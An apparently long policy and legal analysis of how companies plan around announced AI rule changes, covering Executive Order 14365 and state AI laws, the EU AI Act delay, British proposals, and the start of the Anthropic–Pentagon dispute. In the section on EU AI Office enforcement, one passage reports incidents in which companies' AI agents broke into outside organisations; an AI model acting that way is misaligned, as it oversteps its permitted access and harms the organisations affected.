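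A constant yearly chance is a simplification, because promises are most at risk when an office changes hands. If the chance is instead 5% in an ordinary year and 45% in the year a new president takes office, the total over five years with one such change is 55%, almost the same as at a steady 15%. Over two years without a change, it is under 10%, compared with 28% at the steady rate. A company that needs a rule to stay unenforced until late 2028 to finish a project can therefore be more confident than the five-year figure suggests, but its exposure to a later case over that project hardly changes.

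The penalty in the calculation should be what the company would realistically pay, because statutory maximums give absurd results. With the starting guesses, the $850 billion maximum for keeping TikTok running would give an expected cost of about $158 billion, and nobody thought a court would impose anything like that.

The method has legal and financial limits too. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, which include most large American companies, may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if the likely penalty is smaller than the saving. The calculation is safer for deciding how much to spend on preparing for a rule, or on lawyers where the law is unclear. Averages also understate the risk to small companies. If a company has $150 million in the bank, a 19% chance of a $200 million penalty is a 19% chance of bankruptcy, and it would be sensible to pay well over $37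 million to avoid that.

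## Planning for state AI laws that Washington says it will remove

In early December 2025 President Trump promised on social media to sign a "ONE RULE" executive order, arguing that AI companies could not seek 50 approvals every time they wanted to do something. He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, but the signing did not change the legal force of any state AI law.

A president cannot remove a state law by executive order. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes, and regulations that agencies issue with authority from Congress take precedence over state law. Congress has never given the president power to set aside state rules on AI.

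The order's wording is more modest than the president's post. The official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), commits the administration to work "with the Congress" towards a national standard and tells officials to "check" the most onerous state laws until there is one. Officials must act "consistent with applicable law", and the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. If California sued a company, the company could not use the order as a defence. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a note the law firm ZwillGen published the following week, told clients that state AI laws would remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acted.

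### What the order set in motion

The order gives federal officials several jobs, most of them with deadlines. Here is what each had produced by early December 2026:

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Met. The department has backed xAI against Colorado and Minnesota |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed, with no sign of publication since |
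| Commerce notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | Missed, and still unreleased in late September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed. The FTC proposed a statement on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Clock not started |
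| Draft legislation pre-empting state laws | None | White House framework of 20 March 2026; no statute |

Much of the order depends on the Commerce list. The FCC's deadline starts running only when Commerce publishes the list, and the broadband penalty applies only to states on it. In April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that three tasks due on 11 March were unfinished or unannounced, and a White House official promised more progress in the weeks and months ahead. The FTC's spokesman said its statement would come "very soon", and a draft followed more than two months later.

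The broadband threat involved the most money. Congress created a $42 billion grant programme in 2021, and up to $21 billion remained for uses other than building networks. The order directed Commerce to make listed states ineligible for that money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That limit matters because agencies can attach only the conditions Congress allows. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) lists the uses named in the statute, such as broadband mapping and wiring apartment buildings, and none concerns AI.

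Commerce then held back guidance on the broadband money from every state. Its telecommunications agency said in early September that more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*), and later that month two Republican senators joined Democrats in asking for it. Commerce had promised the guidance for other reasons too, so AI policy may not explain the delay. But the delay weakened the threat to states with AI laws, because a state that repealed its law in 2026 would have waited for its money like every other state.

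The FTC's proposal relies on an unusual theory about Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) said that a company that secretly distorts its AI system's answers for ideological ends may be deceiving customers, and that a state law pushing it to do so is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with the federal scheme. EFF (2026), the digital-rights group, replied that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The objection is strong because every state has had a general consumer-protection law alongside Section 5 for decades, and a policy statement binds neither states nor courts. A company could cite the final statement in a lawsuit, but a judge would decide how much weight to give it.

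The order also protects less state law than some readers thought. Its exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state purchasing appear only in the section on draft legislation, and they do not restrict the Justice Department's task force. ZwillGen, for example, described child safety as exempt from the federal pre-emption efforts.

### What happened in court

The order suggests two main arguments for the task force: that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, and that existing federal regulations pre-empt them. Both have problems. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. So a state AI law is not invalid merely because it burdens out-of-state companies. The pre-emption argument is limited because there are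 few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with.

In its first case, the Justice Department used a different argument. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, did not discriminate. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, making six constitutional claims by the count of the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between racial or other groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

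On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement of Colorado's AI law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order shields alleged violations from penalties and investigation until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. This is much better protection than any announcement, because a court granted it and Colorado's own attorney general joined the other parties in asking for it. Their joint motion mentioned that legislators might replace the law before it took effect. Legislators replaced it in May, before any court had ruled on its constitutionality. Companies other than xAI should check the order's wording before assuming it covers them.

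The Minnesota case went differently. The state's law bans AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, nearly three months after the law was signed. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that the law reached further than federal law, but took no side on whether the court should block it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. The timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that on 4 September the judge refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited so long, and that xAI appealed the same day. The refusal shows that a company hoping for federal help still has to sue early. It is little guide to how the next case will be decided, because the judge did not discuss whether the law was likely to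 be constitutional.

Neither case has produced a ruling that a state AI law is invalid on any theory in the order.

### Pre-emption in Congress

Congress can pre-empt state AI laws and the president cannot, but Congress has repeatedly declined to do so. In mid-2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). Late that year, House Republican leaders tried to revive pre-emption through the annual defence bill but gave up, and the president issued the executive order within days.

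In its March 2026 framework, the administration formally asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. The four-page framework was closer to a list of priorities than a bill, and Axios judged that Republicans would struggle to fit all of it into a bill that could win votes from both parties.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive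 obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place rules for companies that use AI, laws protecting minors, and generally applicable law.

Those three areas cover most of what California and New York require of the largest developers, so the meaning of "new" matters a great deal. If it means obligations that states adopt after the bill becomes law, the existing laws would stay in force. If it means obligations beyond those in the federal bill, much of what those laws require could be preempted.

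After the November elections changed the politics, Trahan published a summary on 19 November that called for "floor preemption", under which federal law displaces only state laws that protect people less. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the bill as being rewritten to protect stronger state rules, and raises the question of who would decide which state laws are stronger. Trahan's summary is only an announcement, so anyone planning around it should compare it with the bill's text. The bill also lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

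Support for a national law is broad, but supporters disagree about what it should say. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). In a post-election analysis, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Lawfare, 2026), Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the midterms could lead to a federal standard.

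### How states responded

Most of the states that matter to AI companies kept passing AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, about a week after the executive order. Minnesota's legislature passed its nudification ban in spring 2026, "nearly unanimously", as the federal judge noted. In October Connecticut began requiring employers to state in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved, and California enacted another AI law, SB 813, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

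The White House had a more direct tool in Republican-led states. Axios reported that officials were calling legislators to get AI bills changed, an approach it described as "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole". A call from a president of the same party can stop a bill even though the president has no legal power to block it. Such calls leave little trace, so a count of the laws that states passed understates the administration's influence.

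Colorado is the administration's best evidence that the pressure worked. On 14 May 2026, 47 days before the state's 2024 act was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing it. The new law, SB 26-189, drops the broad regulation of "high-risk" systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it instead requires transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) objected that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements and gave individuals no right to sue.

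Federal pressure probably sped this up, but it doesn't explain all of it. The lawsuit gave a deadline and an argument to people who already wanted a lighter law. Colorado had delayed the 2024 act once, in August 2025, before the executive order. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) traces the new bill to a working group that Polis convened that autumn. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) traces it to several years of negotiation, during which technology companies had warned that the old law would drive business away. Polis had also publicly supported the ten-year federal moratorium, while Colorado's attorney general opposed it.

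New York narrowed its law too. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million. The amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53 without any help from Washington, and Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind.

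| | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | From 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers and users of automated tools that influence important decisions about consumers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely the same developers as SB 53 |
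| What it requires | Notices, documentation and consumer rights | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | A published safety framework and incident reports |
| Time to report a serious incident | Not a central duty | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can sue | Attorney general only | Attorney general for the developers' main duties | Attorney general |

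Colorado's date is the least certain. The attorney general was to hold a hearing on detailed rules on 26 October 2026, and in early October Mills described enforcement as still suspended because of xAI's lawsuit.

### What companies did

Law firms mostly told clients to follow the state laws despite the announcement. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* advised companies to watch federal developments while preparing to comply with the many state laws about to take effect. Proskauer (2026) told employers that spring to prepare for the Colorado act as though it would take effect on 30 June, while watching the xAI case.

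The advice was sound, but some of the work it led to was wasted. An employer that finished its Colorado preparations in early May had built procedures for duties that the state abolished less than two weeks later. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the new law still applies broadly to AI in important decisions, so an inventory of the systems the employer uses to make those decisions would still be useful, unlike assessments written only to satisfy the old law.

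Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, about a week after the president signed the order. A company that expected Washington to remove the law soon would have had a reason to wait. But the law's duties were close to what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily, so publishing took little extra effort.

xAI is more revealing, because it had both a strong motive to resist and the Justice Department on its side. It had already changed its Grok chatbot in Minnesota before the judge refused to block the law, as Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports. At $500,000 per violation, with every image potentially a separate one, waiting for a ruling would have been reckless. The company fought the law in court and changed the product anyway.

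### Working out a decision under SB 53

Suppose a developer passes $500 million in revenue for the first time in 2026, so SB 53's heavier duties apply to it from 1 January 2027. Its managers have read about the executive order and the bills in Congress, and wonder whether to do nothing until 1 July. The cost figures below are hypothetical.

The company expects to spend $1.5 million setting up a compliance programme and $1 million a year running it. If Congress or a court removes the law before July, most of the set-up work would still be useful, because a pre-emption statute would probably contain its own federal transparency duties and big customers ask for similar documents. Suppose the other 40% of the set-up cost, or $600,000, would be wasted.

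The company saves $500,000 in running costs by waiting six months. It also saves an average of $600,000 × p in wasted set-up costs, where p is the chance that the law is removed in that time. If the law is still in place in July, the company pays for the set-up then.

Against that, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In six months the company would fail to publish a safety framework and a report on one new model. It would also miss two quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires on the risks from its internal use of its own models. If each missing document counts as one violation, the ceiling is $4 million. Waiting pays only if the company expects to be fined less, on average, than it saves:

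| Chance that the law falls by 1 July 2027 | Average saving from waiting | Waiting is cheaper only if expected fines are below this share of the $4 million ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | 12.5% |
| 5% | $530,000 | 13.3% |
| 20% | $620,000 | 15.5% |
| 50% | $800,000 | 20% |
| 100% | $1.1 million | 27.5% |

About 5% seems a fair guess for the chance that Washington will remove the law. Congress has more than once refused to pre-empt state AI laws, the bill's main Democratic sponsor now wants to preserve stronger ones, and the task force's known cases concern other states. At 5%, Washington's announcements are worth about $30,000 to this company. The other $500,000 is what the company would save by breaking the law for six months, even if the president had never signed the order.

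The table assumes that pre-emption would not cancel fines for the months before it. A statute that stopped states from enforcing their AI laws, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, could block those fines too. That would multiply the ceiling by (1 − p). At p = 5% the threshold rises only to about 14%, but at p = 50% it reaches 40%, so a company that seriously expects pre-emption should read the enforcement clause first.

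Complying on time is the better choice, although a cynical company looking only at fines might wait because the maximum is low. Anyone can check a company's website for a missing safety framework, directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, and New York's act starts on the same day with its own fines. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a first-year cost of $2.5 million is under 0.5% of revenue, and the company can limit the waste by doing the reusable work first.

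Once the programme exists, the legal risk is breaking its commitments, because SB 53 also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of such a failure when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it. It is therefore safer for a company to publish a short framework it can follow than to promise more than it can do.

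Waiting to invest has more value under a law like Colorado's original act, where preparation was expensive, much of it had no other use, and repeal was plausible. But the decision depended on the chance that Colorado's own legislature would act, which a company watching only Washington would have missed.

### Whether the order lightens the load

The administration argues that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws regulate conduct far beyond their borders. The reporting deadlines in the table above give some support to the argument about compliance. A developer that has a serious incident in 2027 may have to tell New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days, using different forms and definitions. If 20 states did the same, the company's lawyers could spend much of the first week after an accident filing reports. Colorado's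 first law also placed broad duties on many kinds of companies, not only large AI developers.

The argument is weaker for the laws on advanced models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they affect few start-ups. The two laws also don't contradict each other, since a developer that meets the stricter deadline meets both. Even the America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, wants a federal framework to treat transparency and child-safety protections differently from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

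Critics reply that the order has added uncertainty without removing any duties. The FTC's proposal is the clearest example. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal named as its chief target by the time the commission issued it in July. Companies and their lawyers had until the end of that month to comment on a theory about a statute that would never apply to them.

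The critics are right about the legal text but slightly overstate their case about the order's effects. The order led the Justice Department to join the Colorado lawsuit, which helped to pause a law that the state then loosened. But only the states that imposed AI duties have removed any of them. Companies that want one set of rules nationwide would need a federal statute, and the leading bill's Democratic sponsor now wants a statute that would leave stronger state laws in place.

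## Planning for European AI rules that officials say will change

The White House promised to remove state AI laws and has not managed to. The European Commission, by contrast, ruled out delaying the EU's AI Act in July 2025, then proposed a delay less than five months later. The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main deadline. A company that planned by the announcements would have changed its plans twice, although the legal text changed only once.

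### The refusal, the proposal and the law

The original Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the cost falls on "high-risk" systems, whose makers must manage risks, document the systems, arrange human oversight and assess compliance before selling them. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, which had an original deadline of 2 August 2026. Annex I covers AI in products that the EU already regulates for safety, such as medical devices, which had an original deadline of 2 August 2027.

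On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies published a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" (Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, answered the next day: "There is no grace period. There is no pause" (Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025)). In September a Commission official told a parliamentary committee that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table (Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025)). On 19 November the Commission proposed an omnibus, a law that amends several others at once, to postpone the high-risk rules (European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025)).

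Regnier's answer described the law correctly. According to the European Commission's transcript of the briefing, his reason was that the legal text sets legal deadlines, which remained true for another year. But his answer poorly predicted what the Commission would ask legislators to do. The September denial was narrower, since delaying only the high-risk rules is not an overall moratorium.

The July refusal also fits the time-inconsistency problem. While the deadline was more than a year away, the Commission wanted companies to prepare, and admitting that a delay was possible would have discouraged them from doing so. Once it was clear that the supporting standards would not be ready, keeping the date would mostly have raised costs.

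Companies could have seen this coming from public facts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, records that the European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for the technical standards on high-risk systems, then an extended deadline in August. Member states were also late, and only eight had told the Commission about their central contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the due date, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese financial news report.

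The proposal then had to pass the Parliament and the Council. The Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed over Annex I, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The text appeared in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, on 24 July. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, by the law firm Garrigues, describes this as "at the very last minute". The Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the adoption date, which conflicts with the Official Journal, so even official summaries need checking against the legal text.

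These are the dates in force in December 2026, from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the parts of the original Act that it left alone:

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; models sold before then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
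| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
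| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### Deciding before the delay was law

Until the Parliament and the Council adopt an amendment, the old text binds companies, national regulators and courts. If the Council had voted in September, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August until the amendment took effect. A company could have argued for leniency over that period, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles offenders to a lighter penalty if the law later introduces one. But a regulator could still have ordered a non-compliant product off the market in the meantime.

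How much a company knew when it had to choose depended on how long its preparations would take:

| Time needed to prepare | Latest start for 2 August 2026 | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 February | The Commission had made its proposal, and the Parliament had not voted on it |
| Three months | 2 May | Negotiators had missed their late-April target |
| Six weeks | 21 June | The Parliament had approved the final text, and the Council had not |
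| One week | 26 July | The delay was in the Official Journal and would take effect the next day |

Companies with the most work to do therefore had the least information when they had to decide. Agent Liability EU, an anonymous compliance site, recommended keeping plans ready for both dates, which was sensible but meant extra work.

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants, and preparing would cost €500,000, of which €200,000 would go on tests and documents that it would have to redo once the standards arrived. If it prepares and the delay comes, it wastes the €200,000. If it waits and the old date holds, it can lawfully hold back its next release until it complies, at a cost of L in lost profit. With p as the chance that the delay arrives in time, waiting is cheaper when

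200,000 × p > L × (1 − p).

If holding back the release costs €1.2 million, waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of a delay is above about 86%. If it costs €300,000, the threshold is 60%. A fair guess in February 2026 might have been 80%, since companies and several governments wanted the delay but the timetable was tight. At 80%, the company facing the €1.2 million cost should have prepared and the other should have waited. Both would have found in July that waiting had been cheaper, but preparing was still a reasonable choice given what was known in February.

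Many companies had less at stake than either example because the Act largely exempts older systems. A high-risk system on the market before the deadline has to comply only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. However, makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A company that planned no new or redesigned product for late 2026 could wait almost regardless of how likely the rules were to change.

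Running costs matter less to the comparison. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, puts the cost of compliance at about €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. For five systems, the sixteen-month delay saves about €195,000. But the company that prepared can also save most of that by suspending its programme, and its inventory of systems stays useful, as in Colorado.

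Companies could defend waiting for the high-risk rules, but not stopping all work on the Act. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks still had to disclose their chatbots to customers from August. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warned clients to keep planning, and noted that a content generator launched on or after 2 August had to mark its output from the first day. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) called it a mistake to read the amendment as a broad pause. A company that had stopped work in November 2025 would also have missed the new ban on sexual images.

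The exemption for older systems lets some companies avoid the high-risk rules for longer than the sixteen-month delay. According to the preamble, selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could sell it for years without meeting the rules. It is uncertain how many companies can do this, because they update AI products often and lawyers will disagree about which updates are significant enough to end the exemption.

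Companies may face the same choice again in 2027. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. Another postponement would need another regulation, and this one took just over eight months from proposal to publication. At that speed, the Commission would have to make its proposal by about the end of March to move the December 2027 date in time. A company that sees no proposal by early summer should plan on the date in the legal text.

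### A year of duties without fines

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, their providers have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models have further duties on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

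The AI Office used the year in between to encourage providers to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that describes ways to meet the duties. In its questions and answers on the code, the European Commission wrote that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would presume they were acting in good faith and would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act". From 2 August 2026, the Commission would enforce all the duties with fines.

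This promise is better drafted than Commerce's press release on the AI Diffusion Rule because it identifies who benefits, on what condition and until when. The Commission gave up very little by making it, since it could not have fined anybody during that year. Elsewhere on its website, the Commission said only that the AI Office "will not necessarily" treat such signatories as having broken their commitments under the code, and it promised nothing about violations of the Act itself. A company relying on an official answer should check whether the same office has answered the question differently somewhere else.

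### What EU law protects

American courts almost never hold the federal government to its officials' assurances. EU courts are more willing to do so, under a general principle that protects legitimate expectations. Anyone who invokes it must show that a competent authority gave precise, unconditional and consistent assurances, that these were lawful, and that a prudent person would have relied on them.

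A dairy case is a strong example of the principle. Under an EU scheme in the 1970s, the Dutch farmer Mulder accepted a payment to stop selling milk for five years. By the time he was ready to resume, the EU had introduced quotas based on how much milk each farmer had delivered in 1983. He had delivered none that year, so he received no quota. In *Mulder* (1988), the Court of Justice held the quota regulation invalid to the extent that it excluded such farmers, because the EU itself had encouraged them to stop.

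Three other rulings show the limits of the principle. In *Krücken* (1988), a German customs case, the court held that nobody can rely on it against an unambiguous provision of EU law. In *Schenker* (2013), it held that freight companies could be fined for a cartel even though their lawyers and an Austrian court had considered the arrangement lawful. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), it upheld fines that the Commission had set by applying new guidelines to a cartel's earlier conduct, because companies should expect the Commission to raise fine levels.

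A company that spent money because Regnier had ruled out a pause could not have used the principle to recover it, since a prudent company knows that legislators may change the rules. A company that stopped work in November 2025 also could not have defended itself with the Commission's proposal if the Parliament had rejected it, because the Commission can't give assurances about how the Parliament will vote.

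Signatories of the code have a better claim, though a small one. For example, a provider might have signed in August 2025 and finished its security measures the following March. If the Commission tried to fine it in 2027 for the months in between, the provider could argue that a competent office had given it a specific assurance, that it had signed the code in return, and that the power to fine did not exist during those months. The Commission could point to the weaker wording and to the Act, which has no exemption for signatories. The provider would probably win, but it would probably lose if the measures were still missing in September 2026, because the promise would have expired and the breach would be continuing.

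Signing the code gives providers less protection in the long run than the European Commission's publicity suggests. The Commission told them that signing would bring "more legal certainty" than other ways of proving compliance, and it does focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code. But legislators wrote in the preamble to the 2026 amendment that such codes "have limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards give that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines on which models the Act covers are not legally binding either, according to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

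The AI Office's promise also does not bind national courts. National regulators cannot fine a provider under the Act's rules on general-purpose models, because only the Commission enforces them, but an author can still sue in a national court under copyright law. In the closest precedent, a set of perfume cases from 1980, the Commission had written to the manufacturers that it saw no reason to act against their distribution agreements under competition law. The Court of Justice held that French courts could consider the letters but reach a different conclusion. A rival company might even try to sue under the Act itself. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice let a grape grower sue a competitor for breaking EU rules on fruit quality. It is unsettled whether that reasoning extends to rules that only the Commission may enforce.

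The AI Office kept to the promised end date. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code, received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, traces those requests to summer incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

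On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The law does allow such recalls, but "fully enforced" is an overstatement because the high-risk rules won't apply for another year. The unit that evaluates models also had limited capacity, with 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A provider's chance of a fine in the first year is probably low, although the AI Office has shown that it will ask questions quickly.

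### The British law that has not arrived

In Britain, by contrast, officials promised new duties, and companies had to decide whether to prepare for them. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but it did not list an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would come within the next year, but it did not.

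Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that by October 2026 ministers under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Among other gaps, it identified that there was no statutory power to get access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous development.

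On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a new law on the most advanced AI and a legal duty to test models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reports two reasons: Britain could lose access to the newest models, and no country could pass such a law alone. The first reason is more serious. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models early because American companies let it, and officials fear it could lose that access if Britain created a new regulator. The second is hard to accept because California, one American state, already regulates the largest developers. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

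*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that ministers added in October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The clause would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It is at odds with what Reynolds said in his television interview, but companies will have to follow it if Parliament passes it.

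A company that has ignored Britain's promises of an AI law since 2024 has broken no law and lost nothing, because the promises created no legal duties. Waiting until a bill appears is usually safe, since a bill normally takes months to pass and leaves time to prepare. The October clause is an exception, because ministers added it to a bill that was already partway through Parliament. Companies that sell advanced models in Britain should therefore check amendments to bills on related subjects as well as watch for an AI bill. Those that already meet the EU's rules have much of the paperwork that a British law would probably require.

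## Responding to a threat that goes further than the statute: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies could safely ignore British ministers' talk of an AI law. American military contractors were in a harder position on 27 February 2026, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they must stop doing business with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. No statute gave him that power, as the government's lawyers later conceded. Before any court had ruled, many contractors were already looking for ways to drop Anthropic.

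### The dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of how the relationship broke down is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires on it without a human decision.

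In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight on its own, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

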